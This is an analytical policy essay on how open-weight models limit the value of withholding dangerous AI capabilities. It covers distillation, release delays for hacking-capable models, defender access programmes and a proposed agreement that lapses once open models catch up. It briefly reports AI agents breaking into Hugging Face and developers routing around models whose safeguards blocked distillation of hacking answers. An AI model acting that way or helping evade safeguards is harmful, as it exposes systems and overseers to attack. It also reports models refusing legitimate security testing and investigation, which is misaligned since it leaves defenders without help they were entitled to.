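Suppose a closed developer holds a model back for $w$ months, which delays the first open model to match it by $s \times w$ months. The value of $s$ is 1 if open developers rely entirely on access to the closed model, and 0 if they would have reached the same level at the same time anyway. If the developer holds the model back for three months and $s$ is 0.5, the floor reaches that level six weeks later.

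The floor argument treats $s$ as 0. If $s$ is higher, the argument understates the value of restraint above the floor, because releasing a new capability helps others make it downloadable. The conclusion changes little below the floor, where capabilities are already public.

There is no agreed estimate of $s$, but some of Anthropic's observations suggest it is above 0. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, evidently expecting to learn more from it. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not offered to the general public.

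The best example involves hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai built hacking challenges from public records of software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards made the results so poor that Z.ai gave up. Its employees then turned to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says the employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

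Fable's safeguards denied Z.ai one source of training data, but Z.ai found another. An open developer can choose which model's outputs to train on, so one closed company's caution does little if a rival's model is nearly as good and easier to use. GLM-5.3 still nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview, which kept others from copying its answers, but had publicly described what it could do, which showed that such a model was possible. It's unclear how much sooner GLM-5.3 would have reached that level if Z.ai had been able to use Mythos Preview.

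Guarding only the dangerous answers may also be too narrow. Anthropic's research found that a student distilled from a leading model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. The student learns general reasoning, which it can apply to any subject. If so, a company that refuses hacking requests but answers every programming question may still raise the floor for hacking.

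Some safeguards directly target copying. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. The three agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. These measures could slow the floor's rise without the company withholding the model from honest customers, though any customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers.

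On this evidence, $s$ is probably above 0 for closed developers as a group and close to 0 for most companies acting alone. A company whose model is far ahead of every other possible teacher would have more influence.

### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model also became much better at exploiting flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

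Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. Axios reports that Z.ai presented the model as a gift to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

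Z.ai had a recent example to support its view. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models had refused to help.

Brockman took the opposite view. On 17 August he linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but OpenAI's own agents had just shown what such skills could do. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash under the permissive MIT licence while it was still holding back the larger model's weights, so some of the new ability may have reached the public early.

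Z.ai published the full GLM-5.3 model's weights on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell the model as a service. This requirement applies to the largest hosting companies but does not restrict a hacker who has downloaded the weights.

The two-week delay gave Z.ai's partners time to find and fix flaws that existed in August, but it could not protect software written later. All six Firefox versions that researchers later attacked with GLM-5.3 came out after the model's weights did. The model was also still easy to misuse after the delay, as Anthropic later found when it tested the model's safeguards.

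### Why one open developer's restraint does little

The floor for a capability is the highest level that any published model reaches:

$$F(t) = \max_{i \in P(t)} c_i$$

where $P(t)$ is the set of models whose weights are public at time $t$ and $c_i$ is how capable model $i$ is. If a developer withholds a model, the floor drops only to the level of the next best one. If the withheld model would not have been the best, the floor doesn't move at all.

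GLM-5.3 shows both outcomes. It tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so Z.ai's delay had no effect on the floor for general capability. But on ExploitBench it was about 22 points ahead of Kimi K3, the next best open model on Z.ai's card, so the delay kept the floor on that benchmark well below where it would have been for two weeks. A single open developer that is well ahead can keep the floor lower by delaying, but only until another developer catches up.

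Most open developers are not in that position. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes two American models that came out in October, Muse Spark Open from Meta and Beam from the start-up Reflection, which was Reflection's first model. Without them, Lambert writes, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open, the stronger of the two, was still behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

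Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Of these four autumn models, only K3.1 Pro raised the floor for general capability. The floor would have been just as high if Meta, Reflection and Amazon had kept their weights private. Ergo beat the older Kimi K3 on Raschka's index, so if Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, Amazon would probably have raised the floor four weeks later, though by less.

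The chance that everyone holds back falls quickly as the number of developers grows. Suppose $n$ developers are each able to raise the floor, and each withholds its model with probability $q$, independently of the others. The floor then stays where it is with probability $q^n$. If $q$ is 80%, that probability is 33% with five developers and 11% with ten. Real decisions are not independent, since the same scare or law could make several developers hold back together, but one release is still enough to raise the floor.

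Safety work on a model below the floor can still prevent accidents. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. A criminal could use GLM-5.3 instead, but Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. If many of those users mean no harm, a safer American model protects them even though it does not lower the floor.

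### What could slow the rise

Cost is one obstacle. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and Epoch AI expects computing power to remain the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Closed developers can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, an advantage that may grow. But a developer can sometimes raise the floor without a new large training run, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

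Most of the leading open developers are Chinese, so American export controls on advanced chips also hold them back. In April, Epoch thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because China could not quickly make enough chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening. Chinese companies can still rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips. Distillation also takes computing power, so chip controls may slow copying as well as original research.

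Open developers may also decide that publishing their best weights costs too much in lost sales, since other hosts can then sell the same model. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In May, Moonshot raised $2 billion at a valuation of over $20 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was above $200 million, according to Gordon (2026). Investors who pay on the order of a hundred times revenue will want that revenue to grow quickly.

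A company can protect its sales and still release open weights. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro through its own API for 12 days before it published the weights, almost as long as Z.ai's safety delay. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires companies that deploy it and earn more than $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement. Licences like this may bring in revenue without lowering the floor.

Keeping the best model closed lowers the floor if no other open developer has an equal. Alibaba has published most of its models since mid-2024 but kept its best ones closed. Meta did the same in October 2026, when it introduced Muse Spark Open a few days after its stronger Muse Wonder models, whose weights it did not publish. Baidu, by contrast, was committed to closed models until DeepSeek's success with R1 helped persuade it to publish the weights of ERNIE 4.5. A developer that is behind has less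 to lose by giving its model away, and may gain users and attention, so the floor could keep rising even if today's leaders stop publishing.

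## What withholding a capability above the floor buys

A closed developer that withholds a new capability can usually only delay its spread, because sooner or later someone publishes weights for a model that matches it. The main reply to the floor argument is that the delay is worth having. If defenders get a dangerous capability months before criminals can download it, they can use those months to fix what criminals would attack.

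### Time to adapt

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling which AI systems people build and how widely they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They wanted society to adapt as well, by which they meant reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

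In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, applied the idea to the gap between the best models and widely available ones, which she called an "adaptation buffer". She argued that the best model of the day gets more expensive to train each year, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but if it wants to stop terrorists from ever getting an AI that can help them make smallpox, it has to police smaller and smaller computers.

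Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that governments could enforce real nuclear controls to some extent because weapons depend on enriched uranium, though the controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

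Toner therefore rejects permanent restriction but supports delay, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open ones lag behind. Better forecasting can also lengthen the buffer, because people learn sooner what to prepare for. Later summaries tend to omit the role of forecasting. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* starts the buffer when someone first demonstrates a capability, whereas Toner's essay starts it with a clear forecast. By the essay's definition, society can have much longer to prepare than the lag between closed and open models.

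Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or operators of critical infrastructure could be unable to change their practices in time. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The argument also covers only misuse. Toner is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

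### Counting the days

The preparation window is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in open weights. Defenders cannot use all of it. They have to wait for access, and then they need time to find flaws, write fixes and install them. The useful part is

$$W = L - a - r$$

where $L$ is the lag in days, $a$ is the day on which defenders get access, and $r$ is the number of days they need to act. If $W$ is positive, defenders finish that many days before the open model appears. If it is negative, attackers have the capability for that many days before the defences are ready.

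Suppose an open model will match the closed one after 120 days. Defenders get access on day 14 and need 90 days to find, fix and install, so they finish on day 104 with 16 days to spare. Small changes to any of the three figures can use up that margin:

| Case | Lag | Access on day | Days to act | Useful window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 120 | 14 | 90 | 16 |
| Open model arrives sooner | 60 | 14 | 90 | −44 |
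| Open model takes seven months | 210 | 14 | 90 | 106 |
| Slow vetting | 120 | 45 | 90 | −15 |
| Fast repairs | 120 | 14 | 30 | 76 |
| Slow repairs | 120 | 14 | 135 | −29 |

Vetting applicants a day faster helps as much as adding a day to the lag before open-weight models catch up, and it is much easier for a developer to do. A company controls its own application process but has little influence over when Moonshot AI or Z.ai publishes weights.

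Restraint can help even when the window is negative. If the company had released the model to everyone on day 0 without safeguards, attackers and defenders would have started together, and $W$ would have been −90. Compared with that release, restricting access improves $W$ by $L - a$, or 106 days in the starting case, however long repairs take. If repairs take 300 days, attackers have 194 days of exposed targets instead of 300.

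Real defenders finish at different times. Suppose that, once they have access, owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. If the open model arrives on day 120, about 9% of systems are still vulnerable. If it arrives on day 60, 35% are. A shorter lag therefore leaves more targets, but preparation doesn't become pointless after any particular date.

### Claude Mythos Preview

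Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained why in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In tests on flaws from an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's protections absent, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and have a working one by morning. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they feared the transition and wanted defenders to start before similar models became widely available.

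Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. The overview page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Willison (2026), who is outside the company, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

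On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much time these groups had. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and the model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. That lag is within the four to seven months AISI had estimated for hacking. A partner that needed 90 days would have finished 53 days before the weights were published if it had access from launch, but three days after if it joined on 2 June, day 56. The estimate applies only to building attacks, since GLM-5.3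 did not match Mythos Preview at everything.

In the first weeks, partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

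Repairs went much more slowly in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 fixes, according to a message published by the security project Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, and 629 fixes. The proportion fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Anthropic warns that a published fix may still not be widely installed.

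### OpenAI's Daybreak

A few weeks after Glasswing, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a programme meant to admit more defenders. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* quotes the company as saying it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." OpenAI instead checks applicants' identities and gives them more freedom as their work requires.

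In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) expanded the limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. On 10 August, three days after OpenAI warned of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set up two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen hacking requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further for security research. Applicants must prove who they are, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal declarations about their work. From 1 September, individual users also needed a physical security key to log in.

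The tiers differ far more than a reader would expect from their descriptions. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests. The rate was 2% for Blue users and 1.5% for the general public. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, so most of them could not get help building attacks to test their own systems. After 28 August they could download GLM-5.3 for this, although it was much weaker than Sol at building attacks.

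OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, mainly for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff, and hoped they would use the subsidised access within six months.

The programme's public record of repairs is thinner than Anthropic's. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two linked flaws in Chrome's V8, and Google issued a fix. It also found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges in an unnamed operating system, and OpenAI was still working with others to report and repair them. Patch the Planet, which pays security researchers to help open-source projects, produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of completed fixes in an initial five-day sprint.

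Both companies justified their programmes by the expected spread of hacking ability, but neither mentioned open-weight models in these announcements. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. That could describe either an open-weight release or a carelessly released closed model. GLM-5.3 came out less than three months after that statement. OpenAI was vaguer, writing that "models around the world" were becoming more capable.

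The companies drew different conclusions from the same expectation. Anthropic kept the group small while it worked on safeguards, and OpenAI admitted thousands of people. A wider programme gives more defenders early access, but it also adds accounts that a criminal could steal or obtain by deception. A criminal who did so would have the capability well before any open model offered it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

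For most of 2026, officials saw far more repairs than attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true on 3 November, when the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

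Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers are using software that security teams built to test their own defences, in which AI agents search for a way into a network. The NCSC said that one such tool, Artex, was attracting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

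The NCSC's account supports only a weak link between the rise and GLM-5.3, whose weights came out four days before September began. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to the tools' wide availability "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", but does not estimate how many attackers use each. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models through an API, so some of the attackers may have been using closed models.

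The attackers also did not rely on the kind of ability that Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, and said basic good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. It added that the tools made old methods faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave the typical attacker no new capability. The attacks are therefore evidence of what people can do with abilities at or below the floor, but poor evidence about whether the months of restricted access to stronger models worked.

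This also explains how the NCSC could report a rise in attacks so soon after officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching surge in exploitation. An attacker who finds a forgotten password doesn't need a new software flaw. The clearest demonstration that an open model can build attacks on current, well-maintained software is still the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, which researchers, not criminals, carried out.

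The rise still matters for the next preparation window because it occupies the people who would have to prepare. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some companies were refusing new clients by December because they could not keep up, though others disagreed that the industry was struggling.

### Defenders without access

About 200 organisations had been offered a place in Glasswing by June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. For a town's water company that has no access until a similar model is public, $a$ is at least $L$, so it gets no time under the formula.

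People without access to Mythos Preview can still benefit from what those with access fix. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, hundreds of millions of people get the repair. This is the best reason to give access first to companies whose software everyone else depends on. This approach helps less with software that an organisation wrote for itself, or with old equipment that its maker no longer supports.

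OpenAI tries to reach more of these organisations through security firms. Under its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike can use the restricted models on their clients' systems, but the clients never get direct access. A small organisation that can pay for the service can benefit without passing the vetting itself.

Many defenders can also do useful work with models they already have. Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked using Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month-long British trial in which nine government organisations used frontier models to search their own systems, spending a total of £13,000 in usage fees. They repaired every critical weakness they found, none of which showed signs of having been exploited. If these models can find this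 much, lack of access to the best one probably did not hold most defenders back.

Lawfare reports a broader doubt, that open models are improving so fast that the debate over who gets Mythos hardly matters. It cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open model released in January 2026, was competitive with closed models one or two months older on structured hacking tasks. But Kimi was weaker in that evaluation at finding and exploiting flaws, the capability Anthropic withheld in April.

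### Fixes that reveal flaws

A security fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public identifiers of known flaws and the code changes that fixed them, and the model built working attacks without help. Each attack had typically taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. GLM-5.3 did much the same with Mozilla's fixes. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore also gives attackers thousands of hints they can use against anyone slow to update.

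So $r$ has to run until people install the fix. The software industry usually keeps a flaw's details secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. The second delay is much less useful if a model can work out the details from the fix itself.

But the objection is a reason to publish fixes early. In the starting case, a fix published on day 30 gives owners 90 days to install it before every criminal can download a model that turns it into an attack. If the developer waits until day 130, owners have no head start. Skilled attackers can turn the earlier fix into an attack by hand, but there are fewer of them. To help owners install fixes sooner, Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and patches that don't require a restart.

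### Time that goes to waste

The open-source figures are the strongest evidence that defenders may not use the time they get. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust results it would not publish in detail. Anthropic had already said that most reports were still within the 90-day period, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

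By November, the first of those explanations could no longer account for the early reports. Even if all 629 known fixes were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, almost a thousand of those reports would have gone more than five months without a known fix. Some reports were mistaken and needed no fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn by about the fifth month, more than the 202 its ledger then listed as fixed. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but the counts come from Anthropic's records.

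Garrity also found that the totals may overstate the danger from the flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers who leave a minor flaw for later are not wasting the time gained by withholding the capability.

Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Most open-source projects have nobody to assign to such work. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. For these projects, paying people to check reports and write fixes would help more than a better model for finding flaws.

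If defenders waste the delay, the case for restraint is weaker but still holds, because criminals still have to wait for the capability. Honest users have to wait too, so a company that asks them to wait while repairs are made should be able to show that the repairs are happening.

### Biology

The human body can't be patched like software, so biological threats call for other defenses. Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, gives as examples screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing antivirals and vaccines that work against many pathogens at once. Governments could build a stockpile in months, but a new kind of vaccine takes years.

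Suppose a vaccine programme takes three years and begins on the day a closed model becomes able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If an open model offers the same help 120 days later, people will be exposed for 975 days. Withholding the capability shortens the exposure by only 11%. If the programme had begun two years earlier because of a forecast, the exposure would fall to 245 days. Toner thought in 2025 that the forecast for known pathogens was already clear enough to justify starting, since OpenAI had just written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

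Physical measures also matter more in biology. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that monitoring and guardrails don't help against a model running on local hardware, but a laboratory that checks DNA orders can still stop someone who got instructions from such a model.

When a closed developer withholds biological help, it mostly delays the danger, while withholding hacking help can give defenders time to finish a repair. Delay may be more valuable in biology because the possible harm is greater. But no one has yet measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology, so a developer cannot tell whether the delay will last weeks or years.

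## Agreements that cover only the lead over open-weight models

A pact among closed developers can govern capabilities that no downloadable model yet offers, where the floor argument is much weaker, but it cannot take a downloadable model out of circulation. When an open-weight model gains a capability the pact covers, members are again free to offer it.

A lead-only agreement of this kind needs four parts:

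1. A list of the capabilities it covers.
2. A way to measure the best open-weight model on each one.
3. A duty for any signatory whose model is better, such as offering the capability only to vetted users.
4. A rule that ends the duty when an open-weight model catches up.

If $c_{m,k}$ is how well model $m$ performs capability $k$, and $F_k(t)$ is the floor for that capability on date $t$, the duty lasts for as long as

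$$c_{m,k} > F_k(t) + \delta_k$$

The margin $\delta_k$ determines whether the duty applies when the closed and open-weight models are close in capability. If the margin is positive, the duty ends while the closed model is still slightly ahead. A negative margin, which suits capabilities that could kill many people, extends the duty until an open-weight model is clearly better.

The US government issued a rule with a similar structure in January 2025, although it governed exports, not public release. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the government would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient was in an allied country or belonged to a company based in one. The rule exempted published weights and, according to Thompson Hine (2025), another law firm, closed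 models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. Each more advanced open-weight model would therefore have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would scrap the rule, so the exemption was never tested.

### A hacking capability matched after 150 days

Suppose a signatory's new model is the first that can reliably turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scores 60 on the agreed test, and the best open-weight model scores 25. The company can sell the model to anyone for other work, but it must block requests to build attacks unless the user has passed vetting. An open-weight model matches it 150 days later, about as long as GLM-5.3 took to match Claude Mythos Preview at this task.

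| Day | Event | Who can use closed models to build attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first closed model scores 60 | Nobody outside the company yet |
| 14 | The first defenders pass vetting | Vetted users |
| 100 | Another signatory's model scores 80 | Vetted users, for both models |
| 150 | A developer publishes weights that score 61 | Vetted users, for both models |
| 164 | The measurer confirms the match | Anyone for the model at 60, vetted users for the model at 80 |

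Without the agreement, a rival might have reached 60 on day 40 and sold the capability to everybody. The first company's restraint would then have delayed general access by 40 days instead of 150. With the agreement, defenders who get access on day 14 have 136 days before criminals can download an equivalent. If repairs take 90 days, the defenders finish 46 days before that happens.

On day 164 the duty ends for the older model but not for the newer one. If open models stay about 150 days behind, the agreement will always require signatories to withhold roughly the last five months of progress.

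A lead-only agreement costs signatories more than it appears to, because closed developers earn most of their profit from work that open models can't do as well. The duties that expire once open models catch up are therefore the ones that cost signatories least. The agreement limits this cost by covering only listed capabilities. A company that can't sell the public help with building cyberattacks can still charge for its lead in ordinary programming.

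### Deciding when an open-weight model has caught up

Signatories should not measure the lead themselves, because they gain from an early verdict that open models have caught up. Government institutes are more independent and can work quickly. AISI published its analysis of GLM-5.2 the month after the model came out. But the American executive order on frontier models classifies the government's process for testing hacking ability, so outsiders could not check a verdict based on it. A private group could publish its methods, and Epoch AI already tracks how far behind open models are. But people may also dispute a private group's neutrality.

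Whoever measures the lead needs access to closed models with their safeguards off. The Next Web reports that the safety group SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Counting refusals as failures would make the open model look better than the closed one, and the duty would end far too early.

The end date can shift by months depending on how the agreement defines a match and whether it uses public or private tests. Private tests are better because they are harder to train for, but the agreement must set the tests and the margin before anyone knows which company they will favour.

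An open-weight model may also match a closed model on one test but not another, as GLM-5.3 matched Claude Fable 5 at reproducing crashes but not at building attacks. If an agreement lifted all its restrictions on hacking help after a match on any hacking test, Anthropic could have offered everyone help with building attacks while Claude Fable 5 was still far ahead in that skill. If the agreement instead required a match on every test, Anthropic would have had to keep refusing help with reproducing crashes, even though anyone could get that help from GLM-5.3.

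Setting a different duty for each task avoids both mistakes, but only if a company's filters can tell the tasks apart. This can be difficult because reproducing a crash is often the first step in building an attack, and a user may not reveal the next step. The list should therefore distinguish only tasks that a filter can reliably separate.

American export law has a detailed procedure for a similar problem. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the Secretary of Commerce can lift a national-security control on a product, piece of software or technology that a country can already get elsewhere. The alternative must meet four criteria, each of which has a rough equivalent for AI:

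| Export criterion | Possible equivalent for open weights |
|---|---|
| The country can actually obtain the item | The weights are public, not just available through an API |
| It comes from outside the United States | A developer outside the agreement published them |
| There is enough of it to make the control ineffective | The people the duty is meant to stop can run the model |
| It is of comparable quality | It does the same task about as well |

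The quantity criterion usefully adds to a comparison of scores. The regulation's test is whether the control still achieves its purpose, not just whether an alternative exists. An open model that needs a data centre might match a closed one in quality and still leave most amateurs without the capability.

The export procedure is too slow to copy unchanged. The Secretary has four months to decide on a claim from a company or other outside party. If someone filed the claim on day 150 of the hacking example, the decision could come as late as day 270, which would almost double the length of the duty. The closed developer might have replaced its model by then.

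### Whether the duty ends at once or tapers

Ending an agreement immediately when an open-weight model catches up is simple and gives honest users the capability as soon as criminals have it. But a new open model takes time to spread, and until it does, the closed model's safeguards still stop some attackers.

A taper would use that delay. After an open-weight model matches a restricted capability, signatories might first open the capability to any business that proves its identity, then remove the remaining restrictions 60 days later. For hacking, even this short taper would hurt defenders, because security staff would be waiting for help that professional criminals could already download.

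Restrictions on a capability that could help an amateur cause mass deaths should not have an automatic end date. The export rules make a comparable exception, which lets the President keep a control in place despite foreign availability if lifting it would harm national security. The President must then actively negotiate with the governments concerned to remove the foreign source. Negotiation can't remove a model that people have already downloaded, so an AI agreement would need a different condition, such as requiring signatories to show every few months that their safeguards still stop people who couldn't use the open model.

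Once a duty has properly ended, it should rarely need to return, because the capability stays public. This is a good reason to tie expiry to open-weight models rather than to a careless rival's closed model, which the rival could soon fix or withdraw.

Safeguards against accidents and misaligned behaviour should stay in force after open models catch up, because the availability of a comparable open model does not prevent a company's own failures. These duties can change as engineers find better methods, but they should not change just because open models improve.

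### Incentives to end the duty early

An expiry rule gives signatories a reason to exaggerate the capabilities of open models or to improve them. They gain more if the open model only appears to match theirs. Suppose a capability earns a company \$4 million a month from vetted users. If the restriction expired while the company was still ahead, it could earn \$30 million a month by selling to everyone. If an open model really were as good, competition would cut that to \$6 million.

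The company's monthly revenue rises by \$26 million if it persuades the measurer that an open model has caught up when it hasn't, but by only \$2 million if a real match arrives early. Overrating open models is therefore by far the most tempting abuse. Open developers may not object, since a favourable comparison helps them win customers. If an agreement had relied on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro instead of CAISI's, a duty could have ended six months too soon.

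A company also gains from a real match if its sales to vetted users are very small. If the company in the example earned \$10 million a month from vetted users instead of \$4 million, it would lose \$4 million a month when the open model arrived. Admitting more legitimate defenders therefore weakens the company's incentive to help open models catch up, and it gives more people time to prepare.

A signatory could hasten a match by doing little to stop distillation. The leading company would usually lose more than it gained this way, because a rival that copies its answers may learn general reasoning and close the gap in programming too. A signatory with little to lose from copying would be more tempted. The agreement could require every member to maintain basic protections, such as checking identities on suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. Export claimants, similarly, must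 provide any evidence they have of how far the foreign product relies on American technology. A fine would be a better penalty for lax protection than a longer duty, which would inconvenience honest users after criminals already had the capability.

A signatory could also publish weights itself, and a company that trails the leader has the least to lose by doing so. If those weights counted as the new floor, publishing them would end the leader's duty as well as the company's own. The export rules avoid this problem by counting only foreign sources, but ignoring a signatory's weights wouldn't work for AI, because criminals could still download them and the other members would be restricting access to something already public. The agreement should instead treat publishing weights above the floor as a breach of the duty.

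### The White House framework and shared industry commitments

The US government's 2026 framework for frontier models covers much the same developers as a lead-only agreement would, but it works differently. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump ordered it in June as a voluntary arrangement with developers of "covered frontier models". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the term meant closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either condition. It excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

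A participating company submits its model for a 30-day government review before release. During the review, the company limits employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Open-weight models usually lag by four to eight months, so the review takes up only an eighth to a quarter of a company's lead. The reported terms include no comparison with the best open-weight model and no duty that ends when open-weight models catch up.

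The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so these terms come from people briefed on it. The terms may also change. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models.

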